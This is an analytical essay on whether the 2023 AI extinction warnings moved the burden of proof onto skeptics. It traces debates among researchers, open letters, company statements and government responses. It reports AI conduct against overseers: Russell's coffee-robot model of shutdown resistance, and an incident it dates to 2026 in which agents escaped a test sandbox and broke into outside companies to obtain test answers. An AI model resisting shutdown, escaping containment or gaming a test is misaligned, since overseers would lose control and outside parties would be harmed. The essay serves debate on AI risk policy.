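# Whether the 2023 extinction warnings moved the burden of proof onto AI risk skeptics

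## What believers were asked to prove before 2023

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 2023 leading AI scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and governments took up the issue. Some people concluded that the burden of proof had moved from those who believed in the risk to those who doubted it. Whether that is right depends partly on what believers had to prove before 2023.

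In this dispute, believers think the risk from AI is high enough to deserve serious effort now. Skeptics think it is very low, too distant or too poorly supported to guide action.

The believer's basic argument starts from the claim that nothing known in physics caps intelligence at the human level, so engineers may one day build machines that outperform people at most kinds of problem solving. A machine that is good at reaching goals will not necessarily have good goals. Whatever its goal, a machine is usually more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and gains resources (researchers call this instrumental convergence), so a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist shutdown. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build such machines anyway, and nobody has a reliable method for giving the machines the right goals.

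### Burdens, dismissals and deference

A burden of proof is a duty to give reasons. If the side with the burden gives none, the other side's position stands. People use the phrase for three different duties.

In debate, the burden of proof determines who must answer whom. If one housemate announces that the landlord is selling the building, the others may ask how she knows, and they don't have to prove that it isn't for sale. In belief, the burden is how much evidence a person needs to hold a view reasonably, even when nobody is arguing. Barking through the wall is enough to conclude that the neighbours have a dog, but it would take more than a growl to conclude that they have a tiger. In policy, the burden determines who must make a case before a government acts or a developer proceeds. A drug company has to show regulators that a medicine works before selling it, while a furniture maker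 can sell a chair until someone shows that it is dangerous.

In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Leo Szilard, also a physicist, thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped found deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), retold the story in August 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that decision-makers also have to take precautions under uncertainty.

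Some believers in AI risk had assigned the burden of proof in policy well before 2023. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, put it on developers, who must show that their AI is safe, as the maker of any other product must. He added that this is a very high standard, since nobody can show that even one pit bull is safe to everyone. A requirement that no developer can meet amounts to a ban, which is much stricter than the comparison with ordinary products suggests.

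Arguing that a risk is low is different from dismissing it as not worth examining. The Los Alamos physicists showed how to make such an argument in 1945. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk against the extinction worry, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski recounts how someone asked whether the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists analysed the reaction, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. A colleague who laughed the question off would have reached the same answer but left nothing for others to check. Some people still laughed at such questions in the spring of 2023. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) reports that the White House press secretary could not suppress her laughter at a question about AI killing everyone on Earth. Cegłowski also explains that the Los Alamos estimate deserved trust because the physicists understood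 the laws involved fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for machine intelligence, so a low estimate of its risk has to rest on looser reasons.

Most people cannot check such reasons themselves. Epistemic modesty is the view that one should give expert opinion great weight, even against one's own reading of the arguments. A patient who follows a surgeon's advice despite finding an article against the operation persuasive is being modest. A contrarian is someone whose view departs from that of most recognised experts on a question, and a decade ago that usually meant the believer. But modesty did not always favour the skeptics. An economist writing for Econlib noted that journalists could list many very smart people who feared AI and many who did not. In economics, such a split means that nobody knows enough to say who is right, and the economist was "very worried" if the same held for existential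 threats. The economist advised AI's proponents to stop reassuring laypeople and convince Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates instead, which placed a burden in the debate on the skeptics.

### How the worry stood among AI researchers

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading society in the field, convened a panel on AI's long-term future. Yampolskiy quotes the panel's conclusion, which expressed overall skepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever smarter machines, and about any large-scale loss of control.

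David Krueger joined the University of Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, with Bengio as one of his supervisors. *Diary of a Doomer* is his memoir of arguing with colleagues about AI risk from then on. He expected the experts to have good reasons for calm, to be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or not to have thought about it. He found that mostly they hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others at the table looked at him as if he were crazy.

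The subject became harder to avoid in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines would surpass people and then probably wipe them out. Krueger, whom Bengio supervised, recalls him blaming the resulting press coverage on people who "read too much science fiction", and arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. Their exchange on the laboratory's mailing list ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger remembers these years as a time of open mockery, but Bengio's replies show that he was examining the question.

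Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had begun raising the same concern by 2013. Despite these credentials, Krueger recalls, deep-learning researchers dismissed him as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. Journalists instead went to Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook. They were the pioneers of deep learning, which was now winning. Krueger says all three played the risk down.

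In February 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People still repeat the line. Ng gave his reasons in the interview. Translation programs had taken in more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated far worse than people did. He inferred that human learning works very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Ng thought evil AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, and he did not know how to work productively on something so far off. The remark itself sounds dismissive, and the shorter version that Higginbotham (2016) heard at a conference a year later, reported in *The Google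 of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, sounds even more so.

Ng granted that there might be a danger but disputed its date. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), the astronomer Martin Rees called the whole disagreement "basically about the timescale". An objection about timing depends on the accuracy of its forecast. Bengio held a similar position until ChatGPT appeared, then cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

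By about 2016, the mockery Krueger describes had mostly turned into politeness. Strangers at conferences would ask what he worked on, hear that it was stopping AI from killing everyone, call that cool and move on to their own research. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult.

All of this is Krueger's own recollection, and he has a stake in it. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that he thinks human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, and that he says he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Texts from the time support the general picture. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quoted Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, who called predictions of computers suddenly turning on people "simply not realistic". Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday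 Invention* (2015), a *New Yorker* article on Bostrom, observed that the people who say AI is not a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence". Bengio has also confirmed his part in Krueger's account. Even after reading a draft of a 2019 book by Russell, he thought the existential concern deserved attention but was relevant only in a distant future.

The memoir oversimplifies the individuals' positions. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed a 2015 open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, as a blogger pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015). The accompanying research agenda warned that a system pursuing a task would naturally try to avoid interruption. Signing committed no one to much, and Krueger complained at the time that the agenda lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support.

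Bengio's public position in January 2016 was mixed too. He told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that runaway self-improvement is "not how AI is built these days". He thought people should still discuss AI's consequences, but he worried more about misuse. Readers debated the interview in the comments on V_V (2016), *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*. One commenter distinguished Ng, who thought human-level AI was ridiculously far away, from LeCun and Bengio, who approved of other people's work on long-term safety. Krueger, more optimistic there than in his later memoir, reported "tremendous progress" in the field's attitude and said that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all moved, though he doubted that the change would come fast enough. Most of these researchers were skeptics, but fewer of them were dismissive than Krueger's memoir implies.

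### Cegłowski and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Cegłowski gave his talk in Zagreb in October 2016, and Boing Boing was still sharing it with readers in 2026, in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* He first set out Bostrom's case as six premises, from the existence of thinking minds to the claim that an AI with any goal will try to improve itself. He then argued against it in two ways.

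On the inside view, which judges arguments on their merits, he found the case full of unwarranted assumptions. He argued that a large advantage in intelligence need not bring control, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. He also argued that working AI had come from training relatively simple networks on huge amounts of data, and that these networks had no part a machine could keep adjusting to make itself smarter, short of retraining on more data. He said programmers cannot build a secure webcam, so they will hardly code a stable morality into a superintelligence at the first attempt. That argument supports the believers' case, because they would see the same difficulty as the source of the danger.

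Taking the outside view means judging an argument by who is making it, not by its content. Cegłowski advised that if people in funny robes come to the door with an airtight case that a UFO is on its way, one should distrust the case because of the robes. He saw many similar reasons to distrust AI believers, such as their grandiosity, promises of immortality, belief in a God that one builds oneself, and need for money.

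The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to control smarter-than-human AI, replied in January 2017 with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which addresses 22 objections one by one. MIRI responds to the cat argument by pointing out that people are easier to persuade, hire or blackmail than cats are, and that a program with an internet connection can do all three. MIRI concedes that Cegłowski may be right about existing AI, but answers that starting work early does not require believing that the danger is near.

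Its more fundamental reply to the outside view is that a listener with no time for an argument can reasonably judge by appearances, but one who has heard the argument should give it more weight. People who relied on psychological patterns of error would have bet against the Wright brothers. They would also have dismissed the agronomist Norman Borlaug had he predicted that he would save a billion lives. Such a test cannot distinguish correct but unusual claims from false ones because it rejects both.

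MIRI's position is stronger for anyone able to judge the arguments. Cegłowski was speaking partly for people who can't judge them, including himself. He used to listen to late-night radio while driving home from the airport and arrive half convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. His rule is sensible for such a listener, but it also sets a burden in debate that no believer can meet by arguing, because it treats a brilliant argument as one more thing to be wary of. MIRI seems to have recognized this, since it hedged by also appealing to appearances, naming ten AI experts on its side, including Russell and, notably, Hinton.

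The reply closes with five propositions that its writer treats as cruxes, a crux being a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk:

- A machine can gain power without gaining benevolence.
- More computing ability leads to more power.
- Self-improvement can feed on itself, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
- Companies have strong incentives to build autonomous agents that maximise whatever objective they receive.
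- A general problem solver without empathy is easier to build than one with it.

Losing confidence in any one of these would make the writer much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. Few people on either side have told their opponents so precisely what would change their minds.

### The coffee robot

The second exchange took place on Facebook in 2019, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. LeCun had posted an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate, and that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse the two.

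Russell answered with a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human nearby may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the reward is 1 and there is a probability *p* that the human switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better for any *p* above zero, even though nobody programmed the robot with hatred or a survival instinct.

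Zador objected that attacking humans is risky because they retaliate. In the model, if pressing the button carries a penalty of *c* for the robot, it will press only when *c* is smaller than *p*. This protects the human only as long as humans can make *c* large, so it is a weak safeguard if machines keep getting more powerful.

LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, much as carmakers would be to leave out the brakes. He said they could add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved. If that failed, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing resources. Russell pointed to Facebook, which had maximised clicks, found that this was the wrong objective and dropped it. He took this as evidence that competent people do put wrong objectives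 into powerful systems, while LeCun took it as evidence that they notice and fix their mistakes, as they had with early cars and jetliners. The example supports both readings, which differ on whether there would be time to fix a mistake with a much stronger system. Bengio returned to this point near the end, arguing that as systems grow more powerful, misaligned goals do more harm and give less warning.

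Bengio also suggested that the two sides might disagree because LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure with humanity at stake. If so, they could agree on every fact and still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof in policy.

LeCun's last defence was to demand a design. Until someone had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous machine of non-trivial intelligence, he wrote, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that people could see the trouble with a fixed, wrong objective without knowing how a future system would pursue it more effectively. He could have added that LeCun had no design on which to test his safeguards either. Whatever his tone, LeCun gave reasons throughout, so he was arguing for a low estimate of the risk. In *Review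 of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a reviewer on the Alignment Forum doubted that the participants significantly changed their minds.

### Three demands

Skeptics in these years asked believers for expert support, for a concrete mechanism and for evidence from real systems.

The bluntest demand was for experts. After Bill Gates voiced concern in January 2015, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) told readers that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried, and asked why anyone should listen to Gates. Fame in business or physics did not count as expertise, and if Krueger remembers correctly, Russell's textbook did not count for much either. On the believers' side, Yampolskiy lists the claim that most AI researchers are not worried among the standard objections. He says it is inaccurate and also irrelevant, because scientists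 do not settle facts by vote. He also calls AI researchers the wrong experts, comparing them to cement experts, whose knowledge does not teach them where to put emergency exits.

Skeptics wanted a specific mechanism. Ng saw no "realistic path" from the software of 2015 to a dangerous machine, Cegłowski saw no part of a neural network that could repeatedly improve itself, and LeCun wanted a design. Believers instead offered a general tendency that would hold for many designs. Russell's model shows that this tendency is coherent, but it can't show how often real machines would have the button.

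Believers were weakest on evidence from real systems, and some of them admitted it. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", which could not be tested by experiment with the technology of the day. MIRI agreed that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem", but argued that people have to rely on theory when dealing with existential risks because a full test could be fatal. Yampolskiy compares denial of AI risk to denial of climate change, but still thought "skepticism" was a fair word for doubts about superintelligence because no such system existed to test. Skeptics also had no superintelligent machine on which to show that their safeguards worked.

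## Who endorsed the warnings, and what they signed

Expert support was the easiest to provide of the three things skeptics had asked for, because it required only names. Believers in AI risk gathered them in about ten weeks in the spring of 2023.

### The pause letter

The first list of signers came with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in late March. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write safety protocols, and any system that followed them had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". By holding developers to the standard that prosecutors must meet in criminal courts, the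 signers wanted to place the burden of proof in policy on developers.

The letter does not contain the word "extinction". Its closest reference to the idea is a question about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which comes after questions about propaganda and lost jobs.

Bengio signed the letter, and the Future of Life Institute advertised his name beside those of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Hinton did not sign. When Fortune (2023) covered the letter, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on it. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures, but anyone could add a name, so the total is weak evidence of what experts thought. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gives the organisers' explanations, but it opens with a warning that these may not reflect the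 signers' views.

### Two changes of mind

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio explains his reversal by arguing with an imaginary opponent who sees no reason to worry. The opponent objects that nobody could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew, so rules for superhuman machines should wait too. Bengio answers that he used to think exactly this, until ChatGPT and GPT-4 shortened his timeline to 5 to 20 years. He grants that fundamental pieces are still missing, but says that several research groups are working on them and that governments adapt too slowly to wait until the groups succeed.

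He also split the risk into four questions that experts could answer separately. How likely is it that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford (*A*)? If they do, how likely is it that someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal (*B*), or instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (*C*)? If either happens, how likely is it that existing defences will protect people (*D*)? The chance of catastrophe is then roughly

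*A* × (1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*)

Answering 50% to every question gives about 19%, while answering 10% to the first three and 90% to the last gives about 0.2%. Bengio invited experts to supply their own values. He counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophes, as well as mass death, so the result is not a probability of extinction.

Bengio later attributed his earlier calm to "the trap of motivated reasoning". In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), an open letter to other researchers, he wrote that he had believed whatever let him continue the work he loved. This is a good reason to discount his reassurances from before 2023, but a weaker reason to trust his alarm since then, because people can also talk themselves into fear.

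Hinton announced on 1 May 2023 that he was leaving Google, where he worked part-time according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. The MilSource's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023) quotes him as saying that he used to think the danger was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did. Early reports implied that he had left to criticise Google. He corrected them the same day in a post that appears in Hypebeast's *“Godfather of AI” Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), saying that Google had acted very responsibly and that he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering how his words affected the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Hinton puts the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

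Ng and Rees had both treated the disagreement as one about timing, and these two mainly changed their views on timing, after seeing language models improve faster than they expected. A skeptic who thought the improvement would soon stall had no reason to change their mind too.

### One sentence and its signers

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, released the *Statement on AI Risk*, which Krueger says he initiated. It is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

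Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. TIME called the statement the company heads' most unified yet about the danger. More than 100 AI professors signed, some of them at Chinese universities. Russell and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig, signed, as did Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the standard text on reinforcement learning (training a machine by reward). Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signers on the first day. Popular Science had told its readers in 2015 that genuine AI researchers were not worried, a claim that was untenable after 30 May 2023.

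LeCun did not sign. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but he still thought the fear misplaced. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from his employer, Meta (formerly Facebook), had not signed either.

The Center said it wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose ten researchers in a laboratory each worry about extinction, but each believes the other nine would laugh. None of them speaks, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. A public list of names can end this without adding an argument, because each researcher can see who signed and knows that the others can see it too.

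The statement made concern about extinction a respectable opinion for an AI scientist, so skeptics could no longer treat it as a sign of ignorance. The statement could not show how common the opinion was, because the Center published the names of those who agreed, but nobody listed those who had read it and declined to sign.

### What a signature commits someone to

The signers ranked a risk without giving a probability, a date or a remedy. Someone who expects extinction within ten years could sign, and so could someone who puts the chance at one in 500 this century, because even that chance is worth a great deal of effort to reduce. People who want to outlaw advanced AI could sign, as could people who want to build it first, and several of the signers were building it.

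The statement also ranks the risk from AI only loosely, since "alongside" puts it in the same group as pandemics and nuclear war without making them equal. The headline of the Center's press release went further and placed the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signers had endorsed only the statement.

Signers who sincerely call the risk a global priority cannot also think, as skeptics do, that it should not guide action. The statement therefore separates its signers from the skeptics, but it gives no reasons. A skeptic who wanted an argument to answer had to look elsewhere, for instance in Bengio's FAQ.

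A warning attracts fewer signatures when it also proposes a remedy. Amodei signed the one-sentence May statement but did not support the March letter, which called for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He argues that the models of the day could not act coherently as agents, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

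### The rebuttal of 30 May

The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan, who studies AI's effects on society, replied on the day of the statement with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They assume that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and they ask whether the signers believe that existing AI systems, or their immediate successors, might wipe everyone out. If so, they argue, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should demand that such systems be eliminated rather than try to make them safe.

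Lazar and his co-authors think most signers expect runaway AI only after a significant scientific advance that nobody can yet anticipate. If so, they argue, the harms AI already causes, such as growing inequality and new tools for oppressive governments, should come first. They add that people using AI could do whatever a rogue machine might do, and sooner. They also distrust the company heads, whom they compare to a Prometheus who wants to sell people fire and also run the fire brigade.

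This is an argument about priorities. The three allow that the advances of 2023 may have raised the probability of a rogue AI, and they want governments to apply the precautionary principle to risks that have not yet appeared. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, came closer to dismissing the warnings. Goudarzi quotes her post accusing "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. Even if every company on the list had that motive, the risk would be no smaller.

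Some of what signers said elsewhere supports the rebuttal. Bengio acknowledged that the AI of 2023 was not competent enough to destroy humanity, and Amodei made a similar point with his remark about bacteria. The claim about an unforeseeable advance has less support. Bengio thought "minor algorithmic changes" might close the rest of the gap in just a few years, and he could name abilities that researchers were trying to add, including reasoning and planning. Hinton had abandoned his estimate that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. But they were only two of more than 350 signers, and neither they nor their critics had polled the others.

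Another problem with the rebuttal is that "a way off" does not imply "not urgent". A town that expects a flood in ten years and needs ten years to build a sea wall has to start building now. Bengio argues for early regulation in the same way, and his argument holds for a danger 5 to 20 years away if society is slow to prepare.

A company head who fears the technology can answer the challenge to shut down the data centres by saying that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. That answer is coherent, but an executive who doesn't fear the technology could give it too, so outsiders can't learn much about what executives believe from their decision to continue.

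### From a priority to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signers wanted governments to prohibit its development until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". One signer, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the call was now for a global ban instead of a temporary pause.

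The text assigns the burden of proof in policy more plainly than any of the earlier ones. The ban would stay in place without the required scientific consensus, so skeptics who want superintelligence built would have to persuade most scientists. Doubts about the believers' arguments would not be enough.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. The Future of Life Institute also listed eight Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The executives it named came from smaller companies and did not include Altman, Hassabis or Amodei. The organisers later counted more than 134,000 signatories, but not all of them signed because of extinction. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports that the preamble lists economic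 obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control before "even potential human extinction", so someone worried only about jobs could also sign in good conscience.

In January, Amodei (2026) criticised people who sounded like this, complaining in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Eight months later he called for a slowdown.

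### The warnings from inside the companies

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Altman said that OpenAI had paused its model training, and that the world might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare. Skeptics had long asked for evidence from real systems. The incident was an example of a real system committing crimes nobody had asked for to raise its score, though it was still far from a threat to the species.

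A week later, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

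*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list posted on the day of release, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Sixty-two worked at Meta, whose leaders had not signed in 2023. Seventy signers left comments, and their views varied widely. One Anthropic employee called the industry's course "insane and suicidal", while another did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. A data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were most likely but the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder then at Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the letter would help establish common knowledge, which had been the Center for AI Safety's aim three years earlier.

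For once somebody also counted the people who had not signed. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a tally that sets the signatures against staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

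The 96% of staff in the last row who had not signed may agree or disagree with the letter. The tally is from the first evening, the staff count includes recruiters and salespeople, and some people who agree with a letter never sign it. The famous names at the top don't prove that the rest of the staff agree. Only a survey that puts the same question to everyone, or to a random sample, can settle how common a view is.

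Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. He said experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%-plus chance of destroying civilisation, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed that way about its chance of collapse. thezvi, who shares much of his alarm, replied that the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because any more explicit wording would have lost signers. Both can be right, because a letter drafted to win as many names as possible will understate the views of its most worried signers and may overstate those of its least worried.

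### Coxon, Hubinger and the call to slow down

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports his claim that executives express fear in private but phrase things sensibly for the press. If he is right, executives' public statements understate their concern, but outsiders can't check private conversations.

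Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), agreed with him publicly. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The 2023 statement gave neither a probability nor a date. Hubinger offered no calculation for his estimate, which concerns future systems. He considers the risk from existing models low, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton had left the company's safety team two weeks earlier. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that humanity may not survive the arrival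 of machines smarter than any human.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly one million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. The argument had hardly changed, but by September the public had turned against data centres and was more willing to listen. Lichtenberg also describes availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether the warning is true.

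Amodei published his call to slow down the same week. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. Judging from the Hugging Face break-in, he also thought that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks why its chief executive should have a say in the pace. A slowdown does suit whoever is ahead, but that can't explain why Altman,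 who was behind, welcomed the idea.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation in November with compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits on self-improving AI, but he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He accepts that developers should have to show outsiders that their systems are safe enough, but not the 2025 signers' condition that development should wait for a scientific consensus.

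Bengio thought this was far too little. He, Altman and Amodei had all addressed the UN Security Council at the start of October, and he found their speeches very similar to his own. On 8 October he asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He has a stake in whether they do, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and he told them it needed people like them. Five days later he and Hinton joined more than 400 scientists in a narrower request for an international body to record every case of an AI system escaping containment (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

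Bengio wrote in his appeal that the company heads had often spoken about the danger but had still pressed on toward self-improving AI, which is not how leaders act if they "truly believe they have a choice". Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had pointed to the same gap between words and conduct in 2023 and concluded that the signers could not think the danger was near. Bengio concluded that people who do think it is near should stop working for the company heads.

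## How governments, the press and the public treated the warnings

In the spring of 2023, the White House press secretary laughed at a question about AI killing everyone. That September, Ursula von der Leyen read the scientists' one-sentence warning in full to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, 2023). But leaders who quote a warning do not necessarily endorse it. Official texts since 2023 differ considerably in which claims their writers make themselves and which they only attribute to others.

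### What governments asserted

Von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, credited the sentence to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She herself spoke of "very real threats" and said the technology was moving faster than its developers had anticipated. She also proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, which reviews climate science for governments. The United Nations now has such a panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has issued a *Preliminary Report*.

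Seven weeks after the speech, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint text at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), they stated that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, and listed "unintended issues of control" as a possible source of risk. The declaration does not use the word "extinction" or give any probability. The delegates said they were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, so a government that found machine takeover far-fetched could still agree to the whole text.

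The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) nevertheless claimed that the declaration recognised "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI". The delegates had agreed that a catastrophe was possible, but not on how likely it was, which is what believers and skeptics mostly argue about.

Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023) records that ten countries, the European Union and ten companies backed cooperation on such tests on the second day of the summit. The list included Meta but not China. A day earlier, Fortune (2023) had reported that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called fears about AI a "moral panic" like past ones about video games and the bicycle. A company can consistently support testing while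 thinking the fears are overblown. The tests probably mattered more than the declaration for the burden of proof in policy, because governments that run their own tests don't have to take a developer's word for what a model can do.

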